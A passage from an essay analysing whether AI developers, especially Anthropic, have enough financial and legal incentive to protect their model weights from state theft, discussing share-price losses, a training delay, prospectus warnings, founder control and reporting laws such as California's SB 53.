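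At $200 billion, the developer could afford to pay, but the victims would have to prove both that it had been careless and that their losses came from a stolen copy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on this and agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under a reasonable-care standard, a developer that took such care and still lost its weights to an intelligence service would owe the victims nothing.

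### A small percentage of a very large company

Even so, $375 million a year is more than Target's total breach costs before insurance, and the developer has this incentive without any law or lawsuit. A board that believed the starting figures would approve a very large security budget.

This argument assumes that large companies lose the same percentage of their value as small ones, which may not be true. At the 0.06% average for larger companies, the protection is worth only $22.5 million a year to the owners. But that average could easily be too low for weight theft, because ordinary breaches at large companies may be small relative to the business, while a developer's best model is a large part of what it sells.

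People who think the incentive is strong can also argue that a developer could lose its technical lead, government contracts and permission to operate after a theft. Once the theft is public, the share price should already reflect the losses investors expect from these effects. They are therefore reasons to assume a larger percentage loss, but adding them to the $15 billion would count them twice.

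Take the lost lead. Suppose a rival with the stolen model takes business worth $5 billion a year in profit at first, and that this amount halves every nine months. The total loss is about $5.4 billion, or 0.36% of the developer's value. This loss happens even if nobody discovers the theft, so secret thefts add about $135 million a year to the value of the protection:

0.05 × 0.5 × $5.4 billion = $135 million.

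The loss could be smaller, because rivals have other ways to catch up. They can *distil* a model, training their own on its answers, or hire people who know how it works. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation can do, since a distilled model may still be worse than the original. Customers with Claude built into their software may also stay with Anthropic for a while even if a rival offers a copy. PitchBook's analysts expect these switching costs to outlast a lead on benchmarks.

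Government contracts give Anthropic less incentive to protect its model weights than they might give its competitors, because it has already lost much of this business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump said in February 2026 he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's revenue still kept growing. A developer that earned a large share of its revenue from defence work would have much more to lose from the theft of its weights.

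The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos in June 2026 showed that a security flaw can threaten a developer's permission to operate. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the government's order took the form of export restrictions, and that Anthropic restored access once the US Commerce Department lifted them. According to Fortune (2026), the government acted over a flaw that Anthropic called minor, and dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal. If a disputed flaw can lead to a shutdown, the theft of a whole model might too.

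A short suspension of sales would not change the calculation much. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. Most of the lost revenue would be lost profit, since the company has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power whether or not it has customers. If one public theft in five led to a month without any sales, the expected loss per theft would be about $1.1 billion, or 0.07% of the company's value.

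A permanent ban or a government takeover would matter far more. If one public theft in 20 wiped out the company's value, the expected loss from a public theft would be 5% of that value, or $75 billion, and the protection would be worth an extra $1.9 billion a year to the owners. But a government might not respond to a theft this way. Closing the developer wouldn't recover the stolen copy, and it would hurt one of the country's leading AI companies just after a foreign state had caught up with it.

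A developer could also lose some of its staff after a theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them, and says those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers avoid employers with poor security, but these researchers are scarce and very expensive to replace.

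### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's *alignment* (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects. No particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying it could last longer if progress by January was not good enough.

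Anthropic's delay probably cost a good deal. Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $7.8 billion. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth and arrives six weeks late, the delay costs the company about $780 million, roughly twice the $375 million a year in the example. If the better security lasts for several years, the delay could pay for itself even without counting the benefit to people outside the company, but not if stronger models need a new delay every year.

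The delay is better evidence than a promise that Anthropic is willing to pay for security. It doesn't establish that Anthropic now spends enough, and the announcement implies that Amodei thought the company's earlier security was not good enough for the next model. The delay also served two purposes, so only part of its cost went towards protecting weights.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed a new model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the later announcement, but investors had probably heard about the delay already, and the shares are too volatile for the rise to show what investors thought of the delay.

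### Warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

A *prospectus* is the document in which a company describes itself, including what could go wrong, before it sells shares to the public. Zhou summarises several of Anthropic's warnings that bear on theft:

- Model weights are high-value targets for espionage and theft by states.
- Competitors that copy or distil its models could offer similar products at lower cost.
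- Those copies could have the same capabilities without Anthropic's safety controls.
- If it fails to keep foreign states from getting or misusing its technology, or merely seems to fail, it could face regulatory action, damage to its reputation and lost business.

The warning about competitors concerns a loss to Anthropic itself, while the one about missing safety controls concerns harm that would fall mostly on others. The last warning describes how that harm could become a cost to Anthropic's shareholders, so the company has at least told investors that it might not escape the consequences if a state stole its model weights.

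Warnings like these are weak evidence of how large the company thinks the loss would be. Zhou's summary contains no probability of a theft and no dollar estimate of the loss. Companies also have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders who were warned about a danger will find it harder to sue if it happens. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages.

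Anthropic also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that can't buy enough cover bears more of its own loss, so it keeps more of its incentive to prevent a theft. But the lack of cover doesn't help third parties whose losses the developer would never have had to pay.

### Founder control and public-benefit duties

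Shareholders who thought Anthropic was careless with its weights could sell their shares, but they couldn't replace the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, because together with the employees they can overrule the Trust.

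This control weakens the threat of dismissal that might make managers take security seriously. It also protects managers who spend more on security than shareholders would like. The share with 50.1% of the votes pays its holders nothing, but the founders own other shares too, so they still lose money when the share price falls.

Anthropic is also a *public benefit corporation*, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In terms of the spending rule, such directors should count some fraction w of the external loss, and choose the level of spending z at which

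−p′(z) × (L + w × E) = 1.

Even a small w makes a large difference when the external harm is large. In the example, directors who valued strangers' losses at four cents on the dollar would count another $400 million a year, more than doubling their incentive to buy the protection. They would still turn down protection costing $2 billion a year.

The law doesn't specify w, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, so people harmed by a stolen model could not. The duty therefore mainly permits directors to spend more on security. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz thinks it does so only sometimes. The delay fits Amodei's account but is little evidence about other developers. Founders also control Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and neither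 has a public-benefit duty.

### Does the law require a developer to report a theft?

In the example, half of all thefts become public. The true share depends partly on what developers must disclose by law. Breach-notification laws mostly cover personal data, which would not normally include a model's weights.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies directly to the most advanced AI models. As enacted, it requires their developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, although the law separately covers harm from a catastrophe. The law therefore doesn't seem to require a report when a state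 uses stolen weights for spying, or when a developer discovers a theft before anyone gets hurt, which is when a report would be most useful.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with a $15 billion fall in value. The law also exempts the reports from California's public-records rules. This should make developers more willing to report, but investors may never see the reports, so the law does little to increase the reputational penalty. It may do more by requiring large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, since customers and investors can compare those descriptions before a breach.

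Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them. Signing is voluntary, and the reports don't automatically become public.

Only American securities law would bring a theft to investors' attention, and only at listed companies. The SEC's four-day rule for material cyber incidents has applied to Anthropic since its listing. Anthropic has described its weights as a high-value target, so calling their theft immaterial would be awkward. But the company could take some time to decide whether a theft was material, and a theft by a state is an obvious candidate for the national-security exception that F5 used. That exception allows a delay of up to about four months, in which a lead with a nine-month half-life would shrink by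 roughly a quarter.

The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the law to require AI companies to tell the government about the most serious risks of misuse and misalignment, especially where the public would not otherwise find out. A similar duty to report weight theft would not make investors punish the developer, since they might never hear of the theft. But it would let the government warn likely targets in time to fix their systems, which would reduce the external harm even if the developer's incentives stayed the same.
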